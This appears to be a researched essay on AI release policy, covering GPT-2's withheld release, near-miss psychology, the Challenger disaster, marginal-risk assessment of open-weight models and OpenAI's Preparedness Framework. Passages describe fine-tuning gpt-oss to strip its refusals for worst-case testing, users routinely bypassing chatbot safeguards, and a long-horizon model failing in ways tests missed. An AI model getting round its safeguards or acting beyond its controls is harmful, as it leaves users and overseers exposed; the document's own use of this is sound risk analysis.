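A small improvement in reliability can greatly increase what a model can do. Suppose a fraud requires 20 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the fraud about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Someone who had watched only the first model would have seen almost no successful frauds and might have concluded that models were useless for fraud.

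*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model trained to work on long tasks, the model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. Earlier models had passed those tests without showing the failures because they had not worked on their own for long enough. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

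A model's uneventful release says more about the next model when the two are similar. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) that OpenAI's practice of releasing models and learning from their use works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He adds that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ too much from the old ones. GPT-3 was a hundred times the size of GPT-2, so GPT-2's uneventful release was weak evidence about GPT-3.

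The record also affects how far to trust the people who raised the alarm. Suppose good forecasters' warnings come true 40% of the time and poor forecasters' warnings 5% of the time, and that OpenAI's staff seemed equally likely to be either. After one false alarm, the probability that they are good forecasters falls from 50% to 39% (0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.95)). After three in a row, it is 20%. A forecaster should lose some credibility after one false alarm, but not most of it, and should lose less if they expressed doubt, because an event correctly given a one-in-ten chance usually doesn't happen.

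### "They were wrong about GPT-2, so they are wrong now"

People who cite GPT-2 against later warnings often leave the argument implicit. Written out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. In 2019 OpenAI warned that releasing GPT-2 would be dangerous.
2. OpenAI released it, and no serious harm followed.
3. So the warning was mistaken.
4. The people who warn about today's models are the same people, or they reason in the same way.
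5. So today's warnings are probably mistaken too.

OpenAI's statement about GPT-2 was more hedged than the headlines. VentureBeat reported that Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said they were being cautious because they were not highly confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones. According to The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?*, their colleague Jack Clark was not yet sounding the alarm but thought that two or three more years of progress could change that. GPT-3 arrived 16 months later and ChatGPT after almost four years, so his timing was not far off.

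But Clark himself later gave a less flattering account, writing in his 2024 essay that OpenAI had used GPT-2 to make "some very confident claims" and had seen the misuses as "imminent and significant". Both descriptions may be accurate, since people can write cautiously about a danger they privately expect soon. It is fair to say that OpenAI took seriously a danger that did not appear on the scale or at the time it feared. That is a weaker criticism than saying it predicted disaster, but it still counts against OpenAI's judgement.

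State-backed groups could have used GPT-2 undetected, so the record does not prove that the model did no harm. It is still reasonable to accept that it did no serious harm, given how poor its text was and what better models have done since, and a critic of the argument gains little by disputing this.

The weakest step in the argument is concluding from a quiet outcome that the precaution was a mistake. A precaution can be sound even if nothing happens, because people have to decide on it before they know the outcome. Suppose a developer sees a 5% chance that an immediate release will cause $100 million of damage, and expects a delay to prevent half of it. The delay would prevent $2.5 million of damage on average (0.05 × 0.5 × $100 million). If it costs users and researchers less than that, delaying is the right decision, even though an immediate release would do no damage 95% of the time.

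In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi defends the GPT-2 decision by arguing that nobody knew in 2019 what a sudden improvement in generated text would do, and that the concerns look silly only in hindsight. He adds that releasing models in steps lets a developer test whether they are harmless while it can still switch them off. This point fits hosted models better than GPT-2, because OpenAI could not withdraw the model sizes it had already published.

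Anyone can defend a single failed warning by saying that the risk was real but small, but a series of warnings can test that defence. If someone issues 60 separate warnings, each accurately giving a 5% chance of serious harm, the chance that no harm follows any of them is less than 5% (0.95⁶⁰). If all 60 pass without harm, it is reasonable to conclude that the forecaster exaggerates. GPT-2 is one case, and OpenAI never gave a probability, so nobody can score its warning this way.

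OpenAI's caution is an unconvincing explanation for why nothing happened with GPT-2. Gokaslan and Cohen published a comparable model in August 2019, and OpenAI published its own in November, so the delay could only have prevented harm in the first months. The best defence of the decision is that a short delay let OpenAI learn more with little downside, though Cohen disputed that the downside was small.

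The argument has some force insofar as the same people are warning now. Clark, Brundage and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, helped write OpenAI's February 2019 post, and all three have gone on warning about AI. Clark conceded that people like him had a poor record on the timing, scale and severity of harms, and then asked whether they were making the same mistakes about the models of 2024.

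But many people who warn today had nothing to do with GPT-2, and the quality of a warning depends on the evidence behind it. In 2019 the digital rights group EFF objected that, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model, it had hinted at dangers without backing them up. A later warning based on measured performance does not have that defect, but OpenAI's record in 2019 is a good reason to discount one based on imagined uses and hand-picked samples.

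Today's warnings may still be right even if earlier ones were wrong and the same people are reasoning in the same way, because the warnings are now about different models. After a false alarm, though, people should check the evidence for a new warning before acting on it. Those who issue warnings also cannot use this reply indefinitely. If they respond to every harmless release by moving the danger to the next model, their claim becomes impossible to refute. They can avoid this by naming in advance what harm they expect, from what kind of model and by when.

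The argument is therefore a reason to trust warnings from OpenAI's 2019 staff somewhat less, mainly on timing and severity. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss a warning about a model that can do things GPT-2 could not.

### How people react when nothing happens

Bayes' rule describes how far people should update, but experiments suggest that they often go further because they treat a lucky outcome as a sign of safety. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), which defines a near miss as a success in which chance prevented a failure.

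Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to judge a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, he had skipped a peer review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. His decisions were the same in every version of the story, but the ending varied. In one version, the mission succeeded without trouble. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the craft could still send its data because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. In the third, the sun's position was unfavourable and the mission failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free success, and lower after the failure. A rational judge would have rated him lower after the near miss than after the success, because the near miss showed that the flaw was real.

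In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and chose between driving through a dust storm and waiting. They all received the same probability that the storm would disable the rover, but those who also learned that earlier drives through storms had ended well were more willing to take the risk. They could accept the stated probability and still take more risk, because the same probability felt less dangerous to them. Bayes' rule doesn't justify this, since past luck adds no information about the risk once the probability is known.

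The description of a near miss can reverse the effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin asked people about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more risks when they saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not occur, but more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened.

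Nobody has shown that luck prevented a disaster after GPT-2's release, so it was not a near miss in this sense, and the experiments do not prove that people drew too much comfort from it. They apply more directly when a developer sees something go wrong without great harm, as OpenAI did with its long-running model in 2026. The company paused access, as one would after an event that could have been worse. It also concluded that the experience had reinforced the value of releasing models step by step. Another reader could conclude from the same events that the company's tests were not good enough to rely on before a release.

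#### The Challenger launches

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation can come to accept a danger over many years. Her case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it.

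Engineers had known about damage to the O-rings since the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They had designed the joint so that hot gas would not reach the rings at all. Vaughan found that over the following years engineers repeatedly saw signs of danger, formally acknowledged the extra risk, analysed it and concluded that it was acceptable, and the next shuttle flew. Each safe return became evidence for the next decision. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, because people inside the organisation came to treat a departure from the design as normal. In her view, most of those involved were following the rules, and their standard of acceptable damage loosened a little at a time. The popular story is that managers knowingly broke the rules.

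Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, criticized the reasoning behind one of these steps. On an earlier flight, gas had burned a third of the way through an O-ring's radius. NASA described this as a safety factor of three, because a ring failed in tests only when the cut was a full radius deep. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to burn at all, so the damage showed that the engineers did not understand the joint. He also reported that some NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

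The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, that record rules out only failure rates above about 12% per flight. The managers would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to support their figure of 1 in 100,000.

Challenger's last launch was also colder than any before it. The coldest earlier launch, at 53°F (12°C), had damaged the O-rings. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until it was at least that warm, but the company's managers overruled them, and Challenger took off at about 36°F (2°C). The four coldest earlier flights had all damaged their O-rings, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones. Flights in warm weather were weak evidence about a launch in the cold, much as an uneventful record for one model is weak evidence about a more capable one.

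The comparison with AI releases has limits. NASA could measure physical damage after each flight, and that damage violated a specification. In 2019 OpenAI had no specification for how much misuse was acceptable, and it found no damage from GPT-2. The failure of chatbot safeguards is a closer parallel, because developers and the public now expect users to get around every new model's refusals. For hosted models, developers can rightly argue that a jailbreak is easier to repair than a burning rocket. Vaughan's account suggests checking whether they have normalised the problem by asking whether anyone would have accepted today's failure rate at the start.

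#### Unusual weather and ordinary weather

Challenger involved a few organisations making formal decisions. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), Frances Moore, Nick Obradovich and colleagues measured how quickly a whole population stops finding something unusual. They used 2.18 billion Twitter posts from people in the United States, made between March 2014 and November 2016. Each post carried a location, so they could compare how much people in a county wrote about the weather with how unusual the temperature was for that place and time of year.

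Moore and colleagues found that people posted more about the weather when the temperature was unusual, but less if their county had had similar temperatures in recent years. They estimated that people judged what was normal by the weather of about two to eight years earlier. Suppose a place warms by 0.05°C a year and its residents compare each year with the weather five years before. The rise they notice will always be 0.25°C, even after 40 years, when the total rise is 2°C.

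Moore and colleagues also measured how positive or negative people's posts were, to check whether people posted less about extreme temperatures because they no longer minded them. Extreme temperatures still made posts more negative, even in places where people had stopped remarking on the weather.

This matters for AI because people often treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a technology has turned out fine. A decline in news coverage of AI-written spam would not show that spam had become less harmful. Moore and colleagues could tell the difference only because they measured comment and discomfort separately. Twitter users lost their baseline within a decade, much faster than the fisheries scientists Pauly described, who lost theirs over generations. The estimate of two to eight years from Moore and colleagues may not apply to AI, where the technology changes faster than the climate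 and users can choose whether to adopt it. If it did apply, most people's idea of a normal language model in late 2026 would come from the years between 2018 and 2024, and memories of ChatGPT and its successors would gradually replace those of GPT-2.

### A dispute over why OpenAI held GPT-2 back

The people who made the 2019 decision about GPT-2 no longer agree on the reasons for it. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people at all intellectual work, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, the only way to prepare was to rehearse by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI wrote was its approach to GPT-2. It now expects gradual progress, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to release the current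 one and learn from it.

Miles Brundage, who helped plan the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research before leaving the company, praised most of the post but accused OpenAI of rewriting this part of its history. Nolan reports that he said none of the caution was based on the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly. He considered the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with OpenAI's present approach, because the company published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one.

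The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage about the motive. OpenAI's February announcement does not mention AGI or a sudden leap. It attributes the concern to four ordinary kinds of misuse and describes language models as becoming steadily easier to steer. OpenAI also expected performance to improve further with more computing power and data. Clark later recalled that when OpenAI's staff looked at GPT-2, they also saw the successors that anyone could build by making it larger, which suggests they expected gradual progress.

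Brundage already held his 2025 position on the day of the announcement. In an interview that day for 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, he criticised the view that AI would not matter much until it suddenly mattered enormously, and said there was growing evidence "that we're in a more sort of gradual world". His view does not show what everyone at OpenAI believed, and some of his colleagues may have expected a leap. But OpenAI's post attributes the approach to the company as a whole, and the company's public reasons in 2019 did not depend on a leap.

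OpenAI's account is more accurate about rehearsal, since the company was partly practising for more capable models. In the February announcement, OpenAI called its decision an experiment and a possible case study for the field. It also quoted its charter's prediction that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, and described GPT-2 as "potentially representing the early beginnings of such concerns". But people can rehearse for a gradual danger as well as a sudden one, and nothing in the announcement, which described the model's writing as "close to human quality", suggests that OpenAI considered its caution out of proportion to what GPT-2 could do.

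Brundage also overstates his case a little. OpenAI did not adopt a staged release until May 2019, and it released each size of GPT-2 permanently, unlike the hosted models it mostly offers now. The earlier process resembles the present one more in its purpose, learning between steps, than in its method.

OpenAI seems to have revised the disputed passage. In the version that thezvi quoted, the company wrote that expecting a leap leads to "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power", and that it "didn't release" GPT-2. The current version uses "outsized caution" and "initially didn't release" instead. The newer wording is less dismissive and no longer implies that OpenAI never released GPT-2, but it keeps the claim that Brundage disputed.

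Brundage worried about what the revised history would be used to justify. He thought the passage treated concerns as alarmist unless someone had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and he called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. Trager similarly said that OpenAI had not shown its new standards to be better than the old ones. OpenAI required less evidence elsewhere in the post, where it wrote that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised, and that it might allow only trusted users access to a future model if the risks became unacceptable.

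## Judging each release by what is already available

Developers often judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and tools. If the model adds little risk, they consider the release acceptable, even if the same model would have alarmed them a few years earlier.

As a formula:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

If fraudsters would cause $100 million of damage a year with the tools they already have, and $103 million if a developer published a new model, the marginal risk of publishing it is $3 million a year. Fraudsters might use the new model for $60 million worth of fraud, but they would have committed most of it anyway with other tools. The $100 million is the damage expected in the future without the release, not the damage happening now, so it should include harm from any similar model that a rival is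 about to publish.

### Six steps for assessing a release

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a procedure for open-weight models. The group included academics at Princeton and Stanford, and staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish open models. One of their examples was the use of image generators to make fake sexual pictures of real people.

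1. Name the threat and who would carry it out. Here, individuals or online groups target people they know or public figures.
2. Establish the risk without open models. Photoshop and face-swapping software already existed, and people had used one Telegram bot to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Establish the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit organisation coordinates removals between them.
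4. Look for evidence of added risk. People had fine-tuned open models to depict particular individuals, which made the job much easier for non-experts, and several real cases had caused clear harm.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone, so nobody can stop them from spreading, but platforms can act against versions tailored to this purpose.
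6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people can keep misusing the ones already released.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. They reached the opposite conclusion about software that searches automatically for security flaws. Attackers already had such tools, there was no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws. In reaching this second conclusion, they assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Assumptions like these need to be checked again with each generation of models.

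Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study may still be right, but it does not show on its own that open models increase the risk. A missing comparison also does not show that the risk is low.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure cannot settle a release decision by itself. It does not compare the risk with the benefits of releasing a model or the drawbacks of withholding it, and it covers only the kinds of harm people have already thought of.

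### What the US government concluded in 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, carried it out and received 332 public comments. Those that discussed the method generally favoured looking at marginal risk. Supporters included companies such as Meta and Microsoft, as well as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

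NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. The agency recommended that the government collect evidence, measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, set indicators and thresholds, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew.

NTIA counted a risk from open models as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from comparable closed models and greater than the risk from smaller AI models and other technologies, such as search engines. The risk also had to come from future open models and add to the risk from weights already released. Under this last condition, every published model raises the baseline from which NTIA would measure the next. The agency included it because restrictions work best on models that are not yet widely available.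 It also warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one.

NTIA admitted that risks meeting all three conditions were hard to assess. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they learn a lot about the baseline but little about what the next model will add. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency calling it "extremely difficult" to quantify marginal risks and benefits, even if one could predict a model's performance perfectly. NTIA also expected that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release.

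If a government requires such evidence before it acts, its restrictions will tend to come one release too late. NTIA proposed better monitoring, which may shorten the delay. But in allowing releases in the meantime, it made a judgement about who should bear the burden of proof. A government that put the burden on developers could have read the same evidence and asked them to wait.

### How small increases add up

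Suppose every developer follows the rule that a release may add at most 5% to the harm already possible, and every new model adds the full 5%. Let the harm possible at the start be 100.

| Releases so far | Harm possible | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 208 | 5% | 108% |

If each release increases the harm by 5%, fifteen releases roughly double it (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), even though each developer measured correctly and obeyed the rule. At one release every two months, this takes two and a half years.

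Measurement error can produce the same result without any allowance. Suppose each new model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, but the test is too noisy to detect a difference of less than five points. Each developer can truthfully report no significant increase over the previous model, even though the score has risen by 30 points after ten releases.

The doubling assumes that every release adds to the harm people can do and that defences don't improve. Either assumption could be wrong. The harm people can do depends largely on the best tools available to them, so fourteen near-copies of one model would add much less than fourteen improvements. And if defenders reduced the possible harm by 5% after each release, it would end up slightly below where it began (1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 per release). Someone therefore has to check whether drift is happening,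 and a developer that compares its model only with the latest ones can't detect it.

Official and expert assessments have given this problem more attention since NTIA's report. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk, and calls it a "slippery slope" to make open releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones. It accepts comparisons with other models as evidence, but not as the only evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk in terms of existing models and other technologies, without specifying a date for the comparison. Tse and colleagues, who cite that report, write that small increases in risk over successive releases can compound into a substantial one even when each release looks acceptable.

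Tse and colleagues also recommend stricter testing for models that are more capable relative to the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, while one well below them would need only simplified checks. This directs effort to the models most likely to bring something new. But the best closed models keep improving, so a capability that calls for an outside audit this year could later qualify for simplified checks even if it is just as dangerous. Tse and colleagues partly correct for this by asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

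### Moving and fixed comparison points

The alternative is to use a fixed comparison point, either a chosen date or a world without language models. In the example above, a developer that always compared its model with the starting level would see the increase grow from 5% to 108%. With a limit 50% above that level, the first eight releases would pass (1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48) and the ninth would not.

Researchers can estimate a fixed baseline, though only roughly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the frequency of past attacks, case studies and expert review to estimate the risk of a given kind of attack when nobody uses language models, and then estimates how much their use adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares cyberattacks with and without AI in nine scenarios, and in seven of them the estimated risk was higher with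 the AI systems of the time. AI contributed to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack, and no single factor dominated. If the total risk is the product of these four factors, a 10% rise in each increases it by 46%.

The researchers advised against basing decisions on their exact figures. Comparisons with a world without AI also become more speculative every year, since nobody can observe what criminals would be doing in 2026 if language models did not exist.

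A fixed comparison point can also rule out harmless releases, such as another copy of GPT-2 today, which a moving comparison would rightly allow. A developer deciding whether withholding a model would help needs a moving comparison, because it estimates what that one release will change. A fixed comparison is still needed to tell whether the accepted level of risk has drifted, since it shows how far the world has already changed.

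The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described the choice in similar terms in 2025. Fixed historical standards are consistent and clear, but can put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals use weaker safeguards. Comparisons with the current state of the world adapt to new conditions, but may allow gradual "risk creep". The Forum left the question open. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies did not consistently specify which comparison they used. Two companies can therefore both report a low marginal risk but measure it against different baselines.

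### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made the most detailed public assessment of this kind before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered this insufficient because it measures only the published version, which a determined attacker can alter. They tried to estimate how dangerous an altered version could be.

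They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained the larger gpt-oss model further, so that it stopped refusing requests and performed as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks. They then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its "High" threshold in both fields. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. They also compared its biology results with those of three recent open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

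| Tests | Compared with | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, run by OpenAI | o3 | One point higher on one test, lower on the others |
| Biology, run by OpenAI | The three open models | About level or slightly better on three tests, clearly better on the fourth |
| Biology, run by the non-profit SecureBio | o3 and R1-0528 | Similar to o3 on average, about 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 |
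| Hacking | o3 | Never higher |

The extra training helped much more in biology than in hacking, where the original model already complied with every request. In simulated attacks on whole computer networks, all the models failed completely without hints. The altered model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in biology laboratory procedures.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what was possible. OpenAI based its decision to release the model partly on these results, and also considered how attacks might happen and what safeguards existed.

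This is far better evidence than the hand-picked samples of February 2019. OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated what attackers could do with them and overestimated what gpt-oss added, which made its conclusion more cautious. Other weaknesses could have led it to underestimate the danger. A real attacker might have better data or tools. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and several had margins of error of a few points. The tests also measured capability, but marginal risk is about harm, which also depends on how many people would use the model and how easily they could do so.

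A release that only matches o3 is not necessarily harmless, because OpenAI hosted o3 and could still control its use. Wallace and colleagues tested o3 in biology without its refusals, to represent what someone might get by bypassing the safeguards. The result is a reasonable upper limit for a skilled attacker, but it overstates what unskilled users could get from the hosted product and so understates what an open release adds for them. The comparison with the three open models does not have this problem.

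The models available for comparison changed while OpenAI was still testing. SecureBio's tests left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking because they came out after it had finished its analysis. So a few months' difference in timing can change how much a model appears to add to what is already available. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI's release decision for relying on a "moving target", and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. It also objects that OpenAI decided without external oversight. Outside groups ran some of the tests and commented on the work, but none could have stopped the release.

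The "moving target" criticism is only partly fair, because OpenAI also compared the model with its own threshold, which did not depend on what DeepSeek had published. Wallace and colleagues wrote that developers should consider absolute risk as well as relative risk, because a series of open releases could otherwise reach high or critical levels "even without any clear step change improvements". They added that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might cross the "High" threshold.

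### The case for comparing

The best defence of judging a release by its marginal risk is that a developer controls only its own release. If withholding a model leaves the world just as dangerous, the developer has lost the benefits of release without preventing any harm. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists some of the benefits of open models: more transparency, wider testing for flaws and less market concentration. Suppose a release would bring $20 million of such benefits and add $3 million of expected harm. A developer that withheld the model because people could do $100 million of harm with tools of this kind would leave society $17 million worse off.

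NTIA also argued, on grounds of fairness, that without a comparison a government might restrict open models more tightly than closed models or other technologies with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

Other industries also judge new systems against existing ones. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. They consider marginal risk a sensible approach in general, but doubt that it should be measured against competitors' models. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The transport standard gets stricter with each safer train, whereas the standard for AI can get looser with each release when developers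 compare their models with the most dangerous one available.

Even for a single developer, "people can already get this elsewhere" is often only partly true. Williams and colleagues point out that criminals may not know which available model would help them most, or may find it hard to switch to that model. Criminals may also achieve more by combining two models with different strengths. Accidents depend on the number of users, so a second chatbot that gives bad medical advice adds harm if it reaches people the first did not. A developer also has to judge its rivals' models and safeguards from incomplete public information. A careful calculation of marginal risk would include these points, so they are not reasons to reject marginal risk as a measure.

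### What a delay is worth

When people say a capability is available anyway, they often mean it will be available in a few months, and those months can matter. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones in hacking for most of 2025, and that the gap then shrank to four to seven months. AISI warned that the shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. If a capability would cause $2 million of damage a month and a developer publishes it five months before anyone else would, the release adds $10 million of damage. It may add more if defenders would have used those months to fix weaknesses.

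Supporters of release can reply that a delay also postpones the benefits, including tools for defenders, and that it helps only if somebody uses the time. If an equivalent model is already public, as with the copies of GPT-2 in late 2019, there is nothing left to delay. The objection is therefore strongest against the first developer to publish a capability and has very little force once many others have done so. Developers can account for this in the formula if they estimate the harm month by month instead of asking only whether the capability will eventually spread.

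### When rivals' releases are a prediction

If each developer publishes because it expects the others to, the expectation can be self-fulfilling. Suppose only two companies can build a model that would cause 100 units of harm once either published it. Each is sure the other will publish, so each calculates its own marginal risk as zero. Both publish and cause 100 units of harm that would not have occurred if both had waited.

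Williams and colleagues offer a legal comparison in which a worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can correctly say that the worker would have fallen ill even without working at its mine. Some courts would still hold all five liable.

The usual reply is that a company cannot make its rivals wait by waiting itself. Courts can blame all the mines afterwards, but that does not show how much any one mine's precautions would have achieved. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers should coordinate and objects to "everyone else is doing it" as an excuse for endangering everyone's lives. However, it objects to accepting such reasoning as a general policy, and does not direct the complaint at individual developers.

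The reply is sound if rivals will act the same way whatever the developer does, but developers influence one another. Suppose a model would cause 100 units of harm once public, and a company thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival will publish an equivalent. The company's own release then seems to add only 10 units of expected harm. If holding back would lower that chance to 60%, its release actually adds 40. Developers have a commercial reason to ignore this influence and treat their rivals' plans as fixed. The objection does not apply to models that are already public, because their availability no longer has to be predicted.

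### Who is responsible for the total

The total harm from AI matters to society even if each developer adds only a little, and comparing each release with what is already available leaves that total out. Williams and colleagues describe two ways the total could grow. Several companies could each accept a small increase that goes unnoticed, or one careless company could lead the others to weaken their safeguards quickly. The second danger has become more concrete since some companies adopted clauses that let them relax their rules if a rival releases first.

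Developers can reply that none of them controls the total amount of possible misuse, and that limiting it would be unfair. Under the 50% limit in the earlier example, the ninth developer has to stop even though its model adds the same 5% as the first. Such a limit favours developers that publish early, which could make them rush. The benefits of open models and the strength of society's defences also grow over time, so a rise in total possible misuse does not prove that society is worse off.

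These are good reasons not to rely on individual companies to track the total, but the total still matters. A government or a shared industry body could track it against a fixed date and apply the same tests to everyone. Semafor reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive had suggested testing all powerful models, not only open ones. Such a rule would remove much of the pressure to match the least careful competitor, though only in the countries that adopted it.

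*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks less of developers. They would state which comparison they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. For hosted models, they could do this by tightening safeguards or withdrawing access. For open models, the reduction would have to come mostly from better defences against attacks. Wallace and colleagues also urge more investment in these defences.

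## Capability thresholds set in advance and how companies revised them

In 2019, OpenAI never said which findings, or how much misuse, would make it stop releasing GPT-2. With safety frameworks, companies try to settle such questions before a model exists. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. The same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks.

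### From a named ability to a decision

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds, such as the "High" level of help with biological threats that OpenAI used to judge gpt-oss. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and checks the results against scores, chosen in advance, that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can follow up with slower work, such as laboratory studies or expert red-teaming. A model that reaches High needs safeguards against misuse before release, and enough security to prevent theft. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide under the oversight of a board committee.

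"Critical" is a higher threshold, for abilities that create a new kind of threat. It also applies during development, because a model this capable could do serious damage before release if somebody stole it or it acted on its own.

Setting a threshold in advance should help prevent a shifting baseline, because the company chooses the threshold before anyone has grown used to the model or counted on its revenue. The threshold can also specify a fixed point of comparison. OpenAI measures biological help against the tools available in 2021, so a tester in 2026 can't dismiss a model's help by saying that last year's model already gave most of it.

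This protection is limited because the same company writes the threshold, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the rules. NASA also had a specification for the shuttle's O-rings before it flew, and its engineers repeatedly found reasons to accept departures from it. OpenAI's fixed date applies only to measuring capability. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it also considers the risk from other companies' models, and that comparison changes with every release.

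### OpenAI's rules of 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels of risk (low, medium, high and critical) and scored each model before and after adding safeguards. The 2025 version kept only the high and critical levels.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Only if safeguards reduce its risk to medium or below | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
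| Developing it further | Only if safeguards keep its risk at high or below | At Critical, halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| Critical hacking ability | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software, unaided | Does so in many well-protected critical systems |
| Helping an expert create a new biological threat | High, or critical if the threat is highly dangerous | Critical if highly dangerous, otherwise below both thresholds |
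| Persuasion | Tracked | Not tracked |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors will check the evaluations | Outside evaluation if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and it is feasible |

OpenAI said that it had dropped the lower levels because they played no part in its work, and that reducing risk does not usually require making a model less capable. It also wanted automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch called the new version "clearly better but underspecified". It credited OpenAI with thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together, and with covering the danger that a model misbehaves inside the company. But ailabwatch did not consider the framework much of a commitment, because it didn't specify how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

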